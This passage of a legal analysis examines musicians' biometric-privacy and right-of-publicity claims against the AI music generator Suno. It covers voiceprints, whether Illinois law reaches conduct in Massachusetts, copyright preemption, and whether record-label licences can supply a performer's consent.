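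The screen shows that Suno knew voice data could fall under biometric laws and had a practical way to ask for permission. The plaintiffs use it to argue that Suno broke the law intentionally or recklessly. But the screenshot is newer than v4.5, v5 and v5.5, so it doesn't show what Suno knew when it trained those models.

It also doesn't prove that training creates voiceprints. The upload feature is meant to carry features of one person's voice into new songs, so its software probably has to separate that voice from everything else. Training a model on finished recordings doesn't necessarily require this. Google makes a similar distinction for its ProducerAI service. It warns in the privacy notice that the service's models "may extract a biometric voiceprint" from a user's recording, but says this applies only to what users upload. The distinction would help Suno much less if its engineers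 had processed the training data with the upload feature's voice-analysis software.

The wording might not be adequate notice even for Suno's own users. In an earlier ruling in the Alexa case, the court refused to dismiss a claim that Amazon's notice was inadequate because Amazon didn't specifically tell users it was collecting a voiceprint. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed* reports that the judge considered this a close call. Suno doesn't use the word "voiceprint" on its screen either, and says only that the data "may" be biometric. But the people making the BIPA claim in this lawsuit aren't those who upload their voices to Suno.

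### Singers in Illinois, engineers in Massachusetts

Even if Suno did make voiceprints, BIPA may not apply to what it did in Massachusetts. BIPA has no provision on conduct outside Illinois, and under a 2005 decision by the state's highest court, such a law applies only if the relevant events happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois.

The plaintiffs argue that the singers live in Illinois, made many of their recordings there and suffered the harm there. They also point to Suno's Illinois subscribers. But to explain why they sued in Boston, they say that Suno directed all the challenged conduct from Massachusetts and largely carried it out there. Suno will probably cite that statement against them. Pointing to the subscribers also doesn't help the plaintiffs much on this count, because they say that Suno made the voiceprints before anyone used the product.

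Several judges have let BIPA cases against out-of-state companies continue. In a 2019 case against Facebook, a federal appeals court thought Illinois had probably meant to protect people in the state even if the company did some of the work elsewhere. In 2022 a judge in Chicago reached a similar result at an early stage of a case against Clearview AI, a New York company that had scraped billions of photos for a face-recognition service. The Clearview case is useful for the musicians because Clearview, like Suno, collected its material from the internet and had no dealings with the people in it.

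The Microsoft photo case is closer to the musicians' case, though, and the plaintiffs lost. Photos that two Illinois residents had posted online ended up in a dataset for face-recognition research, which people working for Microsoft downloaded in Washington and New York. The judge initially let the BIPA claim continue because he needed more facts, but ruled for Microsoft in 2022 because too little had happened in Illinois. Kelley could similarly let the musicians' claim past a motion to dismiss and reject it once Suno has shown where it downloaded and processed the recordings.

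### The other voiceprint suits

Independent musicians made a BIPA claim against Suno in *Woulard v. Suno*, almost a year before Isbell sued. The lead plaintiff, David Woulard, is a Chicago firefighter who sings in the R&B band Attack the Sound. According to Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2025), he and several of the other plaintiffs recorded their vocals in Illinois. Much of their case is about copyright.

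Their voiceprint theory seems less precise than Isbell's. Suno (2026) says their amended complaint treats recorded music and distinctive "vocal tags" as biometric identifiers. Such a tag, often a name shouted at the start of a song, can tell listeners who made it, as a signature does on a painting, but that alone doesn't make it a biometric identifier. Isbell and the others at least try to explain how Suno turned recordings into measurements.

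In its January 2026 motion in that case, Suno argues mainly that an Illinois court has no authority over it. Suno says it develops and trains its model in Massachusetts, possibly with some work in California or New York, and didn't single out Illinois residents when it collected music. These arguments are about where people can sue Suno, not whether BIPA covers what it did. They don't help Suno in Boston, where it has to answer lawsuits, but the same facts would support its argument that the events happened outside Illinois.

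Suno has also asked each court to wait for another case. In Chicago, it asked the judge to dismiss Woulard's case, pause it until *Justice v. Suno* ends, or move it to Massachusetts. In Boston, it asked Kelley to pause Isbell's BIPA claim until Woulard's case ends. If both judges had agreed to wait, the voiceprint question would have been on hold until the end of *Justice*, which is mainly about copyright.

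The table lists the main related suits.

| Defendant | Who is suing | Filed | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Woulard and other musicians | October 2025 | Motion to dismiss or transfer, January 2026 |
| Udio | The same musicians | October 2025 | Motion to dismiss, February 2026 |
| Google, over Lyria | The same musicians and Sam Kogon | Early 2026 | Motion to dismiss, June 2026 |
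| Nine voice AI companies, in separate suits | Journalists, podcasters and narrators | May 2026 | Google and Meta moved to dismiss, July 2026 |

Udio's owner, Uncharted Labs (2026), also disputes the Illinois court's authority and asks it to let earlier cases go first. According to Law360's *Woulard et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*, the company argues that a website available nationwide doesn't give Illinois authority over how a company built its technology. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) shows that different judges are handling the cases against Suno, Udio and Google, so the rulings could conflict.

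ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* cites Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, who calls the claims novel and says they could let musicians avoid the fair use defence that AI companies rely on in copyright cases.

The May 2026 plaintiffs include the Chicago broadcast journalist Carol Marin and the audiobook narrator Lindsey Dorcus. According to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*, they are suing Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses Nvidia of taking voiceprints from publicly available recordings to build voice products.

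The case against ElevenLabs may have the strongest technical argument of these, because the company sells software that copies a voice from a short sample. This requires some representation of what makes that voice different from others. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) says that the voiceprint "is the product", which would also be a good answer to a narrow reading of the ban on profiting. Suno's main product makes songs from text, so the musicians can't argue this as easily. But the ability to copy a voice from a sample doesn't prove that a company made a voiceprint of everyone in its training data.

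MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google and Meta asked judges in late July to dismiss voice actors' suits against them. In a separate case about faces, Meta argues that the plaintiffs can't show it used their photos to train AI, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. That argument would be less useful to Suno, because it admits to training on so much of the music online. Reilly could still have to show that Suno trained on his recordings.

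The former NPR host David Greene has had more success against Google under California law. Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a judge there refused in October 2026 to dismiss his case over a voice in Google's NotebookLM. But Greene's complaint is about an AI voice that people can hear. No known ruling in the musicians' or voice professionals' BIPA cases decides whether training an AI model on someone's recordings creates a voiceprint.

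## How the identity claims differ from the copyright claims

Suno's main defence in the copyright suits is fair use, which lets people copy protected works without permission in some circumstances. Isbell and the other musicians avoid that defence by suing over their identities. But they risk preemption, because Suno says that copyright law displaces their claims.

### The copyright suits

The major record companies sued Suno in Boston in June 2024. Their main claim is that Suno copied their recordings to train its models. In September 2025 they asked to add a second claim, over stream-ripping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add ‘Stream Ripping’ Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025). YouTube encrypts the addresses of its video files with a code that keeps changing, and the companies say Suno used software to get past it. Suno didn't deny stream-ripping but argued that it was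 legal, according to Music Business Worldwide (2026). Warner has settled, and Universal and Sony are continuing the case.

UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment make both claims in their *First Amended Complaint* (2026), dated 25 August, six days before Isbell sued. The companies list only a sample of their recordings and say they will add more. *US IP Law Tracker* reports that Suno asked the court to stop them from expanding the case to more than 61,000 recordings. The companies want up to $150,000 for each work, the maximum for wilful infringement, or $9.15 billion for 61,000 works. At the ordinary legal minimum of $750 per work, the total would be about $46 million. They also want up to $2,500 for each time Suno got around YouTube's encryption.

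Universal and Sony say they are not currently claiming that the songs Suno generates infringe their copyrights. They use the songs as evidence of what Suno trained on. In one test, they entered the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" with a description of 1950s rock and roll that didn't name him. They got 29 songs in the style of the original, one of which began with almost the same melody. The lyrics could explain a similar rhythm but are unlikely to explain a similar sequence of notes.

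Some of this evidence could help Isbell's side. The companies say that the prompt "disco abba pop" produced vocals that even devoted fans would struggle to tell from ABBA's. They also say that Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, admitted in a 2024 interview that Suno could already replicate real artists' vocals but was holding back until licensing became less uncertain. That would be better evidence of vocal imitation than most of the musicians' own tests. But it concerns models older than v4.5, and the companies report an equally close ABBA imitation from the prompt "70s pop", so including ABBA's name in the prompt may have made little difference.

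The independent artists in *Justice v. Suno*, led by country singer Tony Justice, do claim that Suno's songs infringe. Suno asked the court to dismiss three of the four claims. In August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV dismissed only one, as MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026) reports. The artists hadn't identified Suno songs that copied their own music. But according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc*, Saylor let the claim about Suno's songs continue, partly because the artists had given about 100 examples of songs that imitated other people's music or identifying features, and had cited Shulman's comments about vocals.

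The claim Saylor dismissed relied on a Tennessee consumer protection law. Suno had argued that copyright law preempted it. The artists answered that they had cited the wrong law by mistake, so Saylor dismissed the claim without deciding whether Suno was right. His ruling therefore gives Judge Kelley no guidance on preemption.

The German case that GEMA brought in January 2025 and largely won was about the melodies and lyrics of songs such as "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". A session musician such as Calle would gain nothing from a similar judgment unless he had helped write the song.

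Elvis Presley's estate has combined both kinds of claim. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the estate and the owners of rights in his music sued Suno in California on 6 November 2026 over copyright and over his name, image and likeness. The suit relies on the Tennessee law named after him, according to *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026). The owners of Eminem's music rights sued separately. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* puts the two demands at hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages. Combining the claims lets the estate seek copyright damages that Isbell can't, but also makes it easier for Suno to argue that the identity claims repeat the copyright claims.

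### Who can sue over what

| | Copyright claims | Identity claims in Isbell's case |
|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | Songs and recordings | A person's name, voice and other identifying attributes |
| Who owns it | Often a record company or music publisher | The musician or, in many states, the heirs |
| What the plaintiff must prove | Suno copied the work, in training or in a generated song | Suno used the identity commercially, or collected a voiceprint, without consent |
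| Suno's main defence | Fair use | Free speech and preemption |
| Remedy | Damages and profits, or a set sum per work, and an order to stop | Damages or profits, set sums under some laws, and an order to stop |

Suppose Suno generates a new blues song in a voice very similar to Buddy Guy's. The owner of his recordings could sue Suno for copying them in training, but probably not over the new song, because it copies neither a melody nor any recorded sound. Guy could sue over the voice and the use of his name even if he owned none of his recordings.

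### Why copyright doesn't cover a soundalike

A recorded song usually involves two copyrights, one in the composition (the melody and words) and one in the recording (the particular sounds captured). Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act limits the recording copyright by allowing anyone to make an independent recording of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording".

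*Copyright laws nuances pose challenges to AI music suits* explains that Taylor Swift used this rule to re-record her early albums, whose original recordings belonged to someone else. Her new versions could sound almost identical as long as they didn't include any audio from the originals. The rule doesn't cover the composition, so a stranger who recorded the same songs would have to pay the songwriters. Eric Lane, a lawyer quoted in the article, wondered whether a close AI imitation might count as a cover version, which the law allows for a set fee. That fee covers use of the song but not the singer's voice.

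In its August 2025 motion to dismiss Justice's case, Suno (2025) argued that a new recording can infringe an older one only if it uses the older one's actual sounds. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno argues none of the millions of tracks made on its platform*, Suno said that even an identical-sounding output would not infringe unless it sampled the original. Suno says its tool generates only new sounds.

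Universal and Sony describe a song that tests this argument. It opens with producer CashMoneyAP's spoken tag, although the prompt didn't mention him. If Suno's model generated the tag from scratch, section 114(b) may protect even a very close imitation. The producer could still object that listeners would recognise his tag, which is a complaint about identity rather than copying.

Copyright doesn't protect the voice itself either. It covers works fixed in a form such as a recording or a score, whereas a singer can use the same voice in many songs, including ones nobody has written yet. Midler and Waits therefore had to rely on state law when advertisers imitated their voices.

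### The voice actors who sued Lovo

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the case over cloned voices, Judge Oetken applied both section 114(b) and New York's publicity law. According to Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, founders or employees of Lovo used pseudonyms to hire two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, through the freelance website Fiverr. They assured the actors that they wouldn't use the recordings commercially and that the recordings were for research or testing.

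Lovo used the recordings to make two synthetic voices, "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", and offered them to its subscribers. Lehrman found out when he heard a podcast partly narrated by a copy of his voice (de Leon, 2025, *Federal Court Dismisses Trademark and Copyright Claims Over AI Voice Clones*). The actors brought a proposed class action with 16 claims, and Oetken decided in July 2025 which claims could continue.

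| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The actors' voices were their product, not a brand |
| Trademark law: false advertising | Dismissed | Subscribers knew the voices were AI clones |
| Copyright: cloned voices | Dismissed | Section 114(b) allows imitations |
| Copyright: training | Dismissed, with permission to try again | Too little detail about how training copied the recordings |
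| Copyright: Sage's own recording in Lovo's marketing | Allowed | The use probably went beyond her licence |
| Breach of contract | Allowed | Messages on Fiverr could form a contract |
| New York publicity law | Allowed | Lovo allegedly used their voices for trade without consent |
| New York consumer law | Allowed | Lovo allegedly misled subscribers about its rights |

The training claim failed because of how the actors had written it, and Oetken thought they could easily fix it. He also noted that Lovo had raised fair use in a single sentence and would have to argue it properly if the actors fixed the claim. So his decision didn't settle whether training on someone's recordings infringes copyright.

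Oetken's reading of New York's publicity law could help Isbell's side. Lovo argued that a 2021 amendment on digital replicas of dead performers implied that living people had no such protection. Oetken disagreed, because legislators had extended protection to the dead on the understanding that the law already covered the living. De Leon instead reads the ruling as applying the new replica provision to the two actors, but Levi and colleagues' account fits the statute better.

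New York allows only one year to sue, but Oetken found that Lovo was arguably using the actors' voices again each time its model generated a clip. Suno released v4.5 almost 16 months before the musicians sued, so a one-year limit running from its release would bar their New York claim over that model. By Oetken's reasoning, a song that v4.5 generated from a musician's name within the year before the lawsuit could still support the claim.

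Lovo copied two actors' voices but hid their names, which is almost the reverse of Isbell's case. Lovo also got its recordings through direct deals with the actors, chose whose voices to copy, and advertised that it could "clone to perfection". The decision therefore helps a New York singer who can prove that Suno cloned her voice more than it helps Guy Forsyth, since Suno produced an ordinary blues song in response to his name.

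The summaries of the decision also don't describe a preemption challenge to the publicity claim. According to de Leon, Oetken dismissed some of the actors' other state claims because copyright law preempted them or because the actors hadn't described them well enough.

### When copyright law displaces a state claim

Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, a judge has to ask two questions about a state claim:

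1. **Subject matter:** Does the claim concern a work of the kind that copyright covers, such as a song or recording that someone has fixed in a lasting form?
2. **Equivalent right:** Does the state law give the plaintiff a right like those of a copyright owner, such as the right to stop people copying, performing or distributing a work?

Federal law displaces the claim if the answer to both questions is yes. It would displace a state law that banned copying recordings without permission, because both answers would be yes. A claim that an employee leaked a company's secret software would survive, even though copyright covers software, because the company would also have to prove a breach of confidence.

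State law can't always fill a gap in copyright protection. Judges generally treat the subject matter of copyright as broader than what copyright protects, so a state can't simply ban what Congress chose to allow for works of that kind. If a judge sees the musicians' claims as being about recordings, the fact that copyright law allows soundalikes becomes an argument against those claims.

### Cases for the musicians

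Federal appeals courts have let several publicity claims continue even though the defendant used a copyrighted photograph or recording. In *Toney v. L'Oréal* (2005), the model June Toney had allowed a hair product company to use her photograph for a limited time. She sued under Illinois law when the photograph stayed on the packaging after that time. The court held that copyright covered the photograph but not her identity, so her claim could continue.

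*Brown v. Ames* (2000) is closer to Suno's business because it involved musicians. A producer and a record company sold recordings by Texas blues performers and used their names and pictures on the albums and in advertising without permission. The court held that a name or likeness isn't a work of authorship, even if it appears on one. The case is a very strong precedent for Forsyth, a Texas blues musician whose claim depends mainly on his name.

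In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a clothing company bought a photograph of surfers at a 1965 competition. It printed the photograph with the surfers' names in its catalogue and sold shirts like the ones they had worn. The company's right to print the photograph didn't protect it from the surfers' publicity claim.

The musicians also cite *Landham v. Lewis Galoob Toys* (2000), in which the actor Sonny Landham sued over a toy of his character from the film *Predator*. The court held that copyright law didn't preempt his claim but still ruled against him, because he hadn't shown that the toy evoked him rather than the character. The musicians could likewise defeat Suno's preemption argument and still lose if the court finds that "Paper Bell" doesn't evoke Isbell.

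### Cases for Suno

Suno's strongest precedents involve people who objected mainly to the use of a copyrighted work in which they appeared. Debra Laws recorded "Very Special" in 1981, and her record company later licensed a sample of it for Jennifer Lopez's "All I Have". Laws sued over the use of her voice and name, and lost in *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006). The court said she was really objecting to a use of the recording that the copyright owner had allowed.

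*Maloney v. T3Media* (2017) extended this reasoning to photographs. Two former college basketball players sued T3Media, which sold downloads of pictures from their games. The court held that copyright law displaced their claim because T3Media was distributing the pictures themselves for people's personal use, rather than using them to sell or advertise something else.

*In re Jackson* (2020) goes furthest in barring identity claims that overlap with copyright. The rapper Rick Ross released a free mixtape on which he performed over a sample of "In Da Club" by 50 Cent, whose real name is Curtis Jackson. The track listing included Jackson's stage name. Jackson didn't own the copyright in the recording, so he sued under Connecticut's right of publicity. The court held that section 301 preempted his claim over the voice in the sample. It also held that the whole claim, including the part about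 his name, was preempted because it would interfere with copyright law without serving a separate and substantial state interest, such as preventing a false endorsement.

All three defendants used an actual recording or photograph, whereas Isbell and the others say their claims don't depend on Suno reproducing one. The court in *Laws* distinguished her case from Midler's and Waits's because theirs involved imitators. On the mixtape, 50 Cent's name accurately identified a recording of him, while in Suno, Isbell's name helps to produce a song on which he doesn't perform.

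### The musicians' three answers

The musicians anticipated the preemption defence and gave three answers in their *Class Action Complaint*. The first is that a person's identity is not a work of authorship, so the claims do not meet the subject-matter test for preemption. This is convincing for names, since a name like "Ed Calle" is not a work that someone wrote or recorded, but less so for phrasing and tone, which Suno could have learned only from recordings or descriptions of them.

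The musicians' second answer is that performers and record companies often hold different rights, and that a right left out of a licence can't be equivalent to one included in it. But under section 301, courts compare what the rights allow their holders to stop, not who owns them. Laws and Jackson didn't own the copyrights in their recordings either, and courts still held that federal copyright law preempted their claims.

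The musicians' third answer is that states have a separate interest in protecting people, which they say Congress preserved in section 301(b)(1). That provision only preserves state laws about subject matter outside copyright, so it adds little to the first answer. The congressional report on the 1976 Copyright Act helps them more, because it said publicity claims could survive if they included something different in kind from infringement, such as an invasion of personal rights. The musicians' complaint about losing control over what people associate with them fits that description better than their complaint about lost licensing income.

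This third answer also seems to address *In re Jackson*, in which the court asked whether the state's interest was distinct from the interests behind copyright. Suno could cite the human cannonball case, in which the Supreme Court compared a performer's right of publicity to patent and copyright law because all three encourage people to create things. That reply becomes stronger the more the musicians stress the economic value of their identities.

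### The law that binds Kelley

Preemption is a question of federal law, so Kelley must follow the Supreme Court and the First Circuit, the appeals court for Massachusetts, even on claims under other states' laws. *Toney* interprets the Illinois statute at issue here, but it is a Seventh Circuit decision, so she may find it persuasive but need not follow it. The same is true of the three cases that favour Suno.

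The First Circuit doesn't appear to have decided how section 301 applies to the right of publicity. Its leading case on the general test is *Data General v. Grumman* (1994), a dispute over software for diagnosing computer faults. The court asked whether a state claim required an extra element that made it different in kind from copyright infringement. Trade secret claims passed this test because they required a breach of confidence or similar misconduct. The court warned that merely calling unauthorised copying immoral wouldn't be enough.

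The musicians' best candidate for an extra element is the commercial use of a person's identity. The commercial part adds little, since most serious copyright infringement is also commercial. The identity part matters more, because a company can infringe the copyright in an anonymous recording without using anyone's identity, and can use someone's name without copying any of their music.

Suno's argument about "a shadow state law IP regime", which Klein reports, goes beyond this test. Even if a claim includes an extra element, Suno can argue that it defeats Congress's decision to leave style free for everyone. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Bonito Boats* (1989), when it struck down a Florida law against copying boat hulls because federal patent law left unpatented designs open to imitation. The musicians could answer with *Goldstein v. California* (1973), in which the Court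 let California punish record piracy when federal law didn't protect the recordings involved. The two sides therefore disagree about whether Congress wanted soundalikes to be free everywhere or only left them out of copyright.

### Which claims are most at risk

Kelley could accept Suno's argument for some claims and reject it for others. The claims over names are the safest from that argument, because stopping Suno from responding to "Jason Isbell" wouldn't prevent anyone from copying, performing or licensing one of his songs.

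Midler's and Waits's cases support claims over imitated voices, but both involved advertising. If Suno generates an ordinary song that closely imitates a singer's voice, a judge may find it harder to distinguish the singer's right from the control over soundalikes that section 114(b) denies to copyright owners.

The biometric claim depends on what Suno stored. Collecting a measurement that identifies a singer is clearly different from copying a song. But if Suno's codes are only compressed recordings, the claim is about copying, and Suno would have a defence under the Illinois law and a stronger preemption argument.

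The claim over training is the most vulnerable. Suno allegedly took the musicians' identifying attributes by copying and analysing their recordings, the same conduct Universal and Sony complain about. The musicians say their claims would be the same if every recording were in the public domain. That helps to show they aren't enforcing copyrights, but it also suggests a possible conflict with copyright law. Once a copyright has expired, anyone may copy the recording, yet a performer's heirs could still use this claim to stop a company from training a model on it.

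## Whether a record label can consent for a musician

Suno now has licences from Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, and it says that v6 learned from licensed music. That is a good defence against a copyright claim by one of those companies. It is a defence against the claims by Isbell and the other musicians only if a music company can also give permission to use a performer's name and voice. Recording contracts usually give a label some right to use a singer's name, but mainly to promote her records.

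### Three permissions in one song

A recorded song involves at least three sets of rights, and different people often hold them.

| Part | Usual holder | What permission allows |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Songwriter or music publisher | Copying the melody and words |
| Recording | Record company, or an artist who releases her own music | Copying the audio, for example to train a model |
| Performer's identity | Performer or heirs | Using the name, likeness or voice commercially |

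Major record companies usually own the recordings in AI disputes or have exclusive licences to them, according to the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review. They often don't own the songs. Universal and Sony's case against Suno includes Chuck Berry's recording of "Johnny B. Goode", but Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* reports that Suno replied that BMG and another publisher own the composition. BMG has since settled with Suno, so Suno may have permission to use BMG's share of the song while still defending itself over the recording. It isn't clear that permission from BMG or the record company would cover Berry's name or voice.

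### An imagined singer's contract

Nora Pell is an imaginary country singer in Illinois. In 2015 she signs with Larch Records, also imaginary, and makes an album. Her contract gives Larch ownership of the recordings. It also lets Larch and its licensees use her name, picture and biography to advertise and sell records made under the contract. Real contracts often include a clause like this because a label needs to put the singer's name on her album and send her photograph to magazines.

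In 2026 Larch licenses the album to an AI company for training. Larch probably has the right to do so, although nobody mentioned AI in 2015. New York's highest court considered a similar problem in 2002. The vocal group the Ronettes had signed a contract in 1963 that didn't mention licensing recordings such as "Be My Baby" for films, but the group lost on that point because it had given up full ownership of the recordings without reserving any rights. The AI company would still need a separate licence for the compositions.

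A user then types "Nora Pell", and the company's software generates a new country song. The clause about her name is much less useful here because the song isn't a record made under her contract and doesn't advertise her album. It may even compete with the album. Courts also hold companies to the limits of a performer's consent, as in June Toney's case over her photograph on hair products.

Larch could have a better argument if the contract let it use Nora's name "in connection with" any exploitation of the recordings. It could argue that training a model exploits them, and that a prompt with her name is connected with the training. That argument is plausible for a notice saying that the company trained its model on her album, but less so for a new song on which she doesn't perform. A clause that expressly allowed AI-generated songs in response to her name would be far stronger.

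Even an express clause might not let a label consent to cloning a musician's voice. California, New York and Illinois have recently passed laws that can make vague clauses about digital replicas unenforceable if the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate them. A 2024 agreement between the major labels and SAG-AFTRA, a union that represents singers, also requires an artist's clear consent before a label releases a recording with a digital replica of the artist's voice. These rules cover realistic copies, so they would do little about a generic country song made from Nora's name.

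If the AI company made a voiceprint of Nora, it would also need the informed written consent that BIPA requires. She could hardly have learned from a 2015 contract what this company would collect, why, and for how long.

Nora could solve most of these problems by giving the AI company permission directly. But she may need Larch's agreement too, because recording contracts usually bar an artist from recording for anyone else, and new songs in her synthetic voice might breach hers. The company would be safest with consent from both.

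### What Warner, BMG and Believe agreed

The Warner agreement of 25 November 2025 addresses identity most clearly. Warner Music Group (2025) said that artists and songwriters would have "full control over whether and how" AI-generated music uses their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions. Suno's *A new chapter in music creation* describes the same opt-in arrangement and says users will be able to build songs around participating artists' sounds.

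That list doesn't include recordings. A Warner artist can apparently refuse to have her voice in new songs, but neither company says she can keep her album out of the training data. The law firm CMS, in *AI developers pivot to licensing* (2025), sees the deal as part of a possible shift towards licensing for both training and outputs. The announced opt-in gives artists control only over the outputs.

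The BMG agreement of 12 August 2026 covers recordings and songs and settles Suno's past use of them. Bertelsmann's *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026), a statement from BMG's parent company, promises payment and protection to artists and songwriters "who choose to participate". MusicRadar's *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal* takes this to mean that Suno gets only participating artists' music. However, Shulman's *Announcing a Landmark Global Partnership with BMG* (2026) links the opt-in to new ways for artists to earn money, so the opt-in could be narrower than MusicRadar suggests. Neither company's statement mentions names or voices.

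Believe, a French company that distributes music for independent artists and labels, followed on 8 September. It announced that artists and labels could choose separately whether to include their music in Suno's new models and whether to opt in to products the two companies would develop together (Believe, 2026).

| Company | Choice over training | Choice over names and voices in new songs |
|---|---|---|
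| Warner | Not mentioned | Artist opts in |
| BMG | Apparently, but the statements are unclear | Not mentioned |
| Believe | Artists and labels participate | Opt-in to new products, with no mention of names or voices |

The Believe deal also covers TuneCore, Believe's service for musicians who release their own music. Consent is simplest for these musicians because they normally control the recording and their identity, and often the song as well. For an artist on a small label, the phrase "artists and labels" does not make clear whether the artist or the label decides.

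Believe had opposed Suno a few months earlier. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026) reports that in April Believe began blocking songs made with Suno and included it among what it called "pirate studios". Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said that songs from such unlicensed models were illegal and would stay so for the foreseeable future. The September agreement lifted the block only for songs from Suno's new models. The change concerned music licences, and Believe gave no sign that it had considered what happens when a user types in a musician's name.

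### What "licensed" means for v6

At the launch of v6, Jack Brody told Axios that the licensed music in the model's training data came from Warner. Suno was only then adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. Brody also said that the training data included nothing from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide. Shulman (2026) was vaguer in Suno's announcement, *Introducing v6*. He wrote that Suno had developed the models "with our industry partners", but did not describe them as licensed or built from scratch.

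Suno built v6 from scratch, but Axios reports that it also used technical lessons and users' preferences from earlier models. If people who typed a musician's name into v5 tended to prefer whichever of the two resulting songs sounded more like that musician, their choices could have pushed v6 toward closer imitation too, depending on how Suno used them. This is speculative, but it shows why training v6 on licensed recordings wouldn't by itself prove that the unlicensed ones had no influence on it.

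In the amended complaint, Houghton reports, the plaintiffs reply that a label's licence for recordings gives Suno no right to an artist's identity. They add that v6 still accepts their names. The first point is convincing for a licence that covers only recordings, because Larch can't sell a right that Nora never gave it. But the plaintiffs go too far in the *Class Action Complaint* when they suggest that performers license their identities mainly for merchandise. Labels also get promotional rights, and a judge would need to read the contract to see what these cover.

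The argument about licences also matters more for some plaintiffs than for others.

| Plaintiff | Who released the best-known recordings | Likely position under v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Laurel Massé | Atlantic, a Warner label | Warner's licence may cover them |
| Joyce Moore, for Sam Moore | Stax, with Atlantic keeping the recordings | Warner's licence may cover them |
| The Chicks | Sony labels | Not in the training data, according to Brody |
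| David Lowery | Virgin, now part of Universal | Not in the training data, according to Brody |
| Jason Isbell | His own label since 2013 | No announced licence clearly covers them |

Suno has a better chance of pointing to a licence for Massé and Moore than for the other plaintiffs. It could also use Warner's permission to support its preemption defence, as in Debra Laws's case, although v6 generates new music and doesn't replay a licensed sample.

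Suno apparently has no licence from which it could claim that Isbell, Lowery or the Chicks consented. If Brody is right about the training data, that weakens the claim that v6 extracted these musicians' sound from their albums, but it would not show that they agreed to the use of their names.

### What an opt-in implies

Suno's offer to give Warner's artists control over their names and voices doesn't necessarily show that it needs their consent, though the plaintiffs could argue that it does. Companies often pay for permission they may not need because it is cheaper than a lawsuit. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 1994 about the rap group 2 Live Crew, which had asked to use Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" and been refused. The Court said the request didn't count against the group's fair use defence, because it might have been a good-faith attempt to avoid litigation.

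Suno can also argue that the opt-in covers a different kind of product. Brody calls the artist-based products "phase two", and Shulman said in September that they were still in development. In one early experiment, the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie lets fans use Suno to change the lyrics and production of his songs. Those fans know they are working with Gatie's music, whereas Suno says it turns a name in an ordinary prompt into only a general description. On that account, Suno needs permission to offer products based on an artist, but not to generate music in a general style.

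Whether this distinction holds depends on what the new products do. If a participating singer's name produces her recognisable voice and a non-participant's name produces only ordinary Americana, Suno will have a good case that it sells two different things. If the results are hard to tell apart, Suno will be paying participating artists for something it takes from other artists without their consent.

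Suno's own rules for users may be a better source for the plaintiffs. In his August post, Shulman wrote that Suno had always prohibited people from using someone's voice or likeness without permission. Suno adopted that rule for everyone, not to settle a dispute with one company. But the rule as he describes it doesn't cover names, so it isn't an admission that responding to a name requires consent.

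The plaintiffs prefer to compare Suno with Udio, which plans to have artists opt in to the use of their voices in remixes and covers as well as new songs. By April 2026, Udio had agreements with Universal, Warner, Merlin (which negotiates for independent labels) and the music publisher Kobalt. Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reports that the Warner agreement covered recordings and publishing, and would help Udio build a service with models trained on licensed music.

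Udio's plan shows that an AI company can ask performers before offering their voices. But Udio made these deals after record companies had sued it too, and Suno had promised Warner's artists much the same choice nine months before Isbell sued. The comparison would be more useful if the plaintiffs said what Udio does when someone types the name of a musician who hasn't opted in, since that is the situation Isbell complains about.

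### Who gets paid

Licence money doesn't necessarily reach everyone on a recording. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that the company's artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Suno has agreed to share revenue with rights holders, but Brody declined to disclose the terms. It isn't clear how much a singer would get, or whether the amount would depend on people using her name.

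Session musicians are in a weaker position than featured artists. They usually receive a fee for the session, and union agreements can entitle them to more when someone reuses the recording, for example in a film. In September 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, which represents many instrumentalists, was in a dispute with Universal and Warner over payouts from AI licences, according to a headline by Houghton. The dispute suggests that a label can make an agreement with an AI company without settling what the players on its recordings should receive.

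It is weaker evidence about consent. A union could win a saxophonist such as Eduardo Calle a share of the licence fees for every album he played on, but that wouldn't mean he had agreed to let Suno's users generate Latin jazz by typing his name. He could also agree to that use even if he owned none of the recordings and received nothing for their use in training.

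## Who can sue for whom, and for how much

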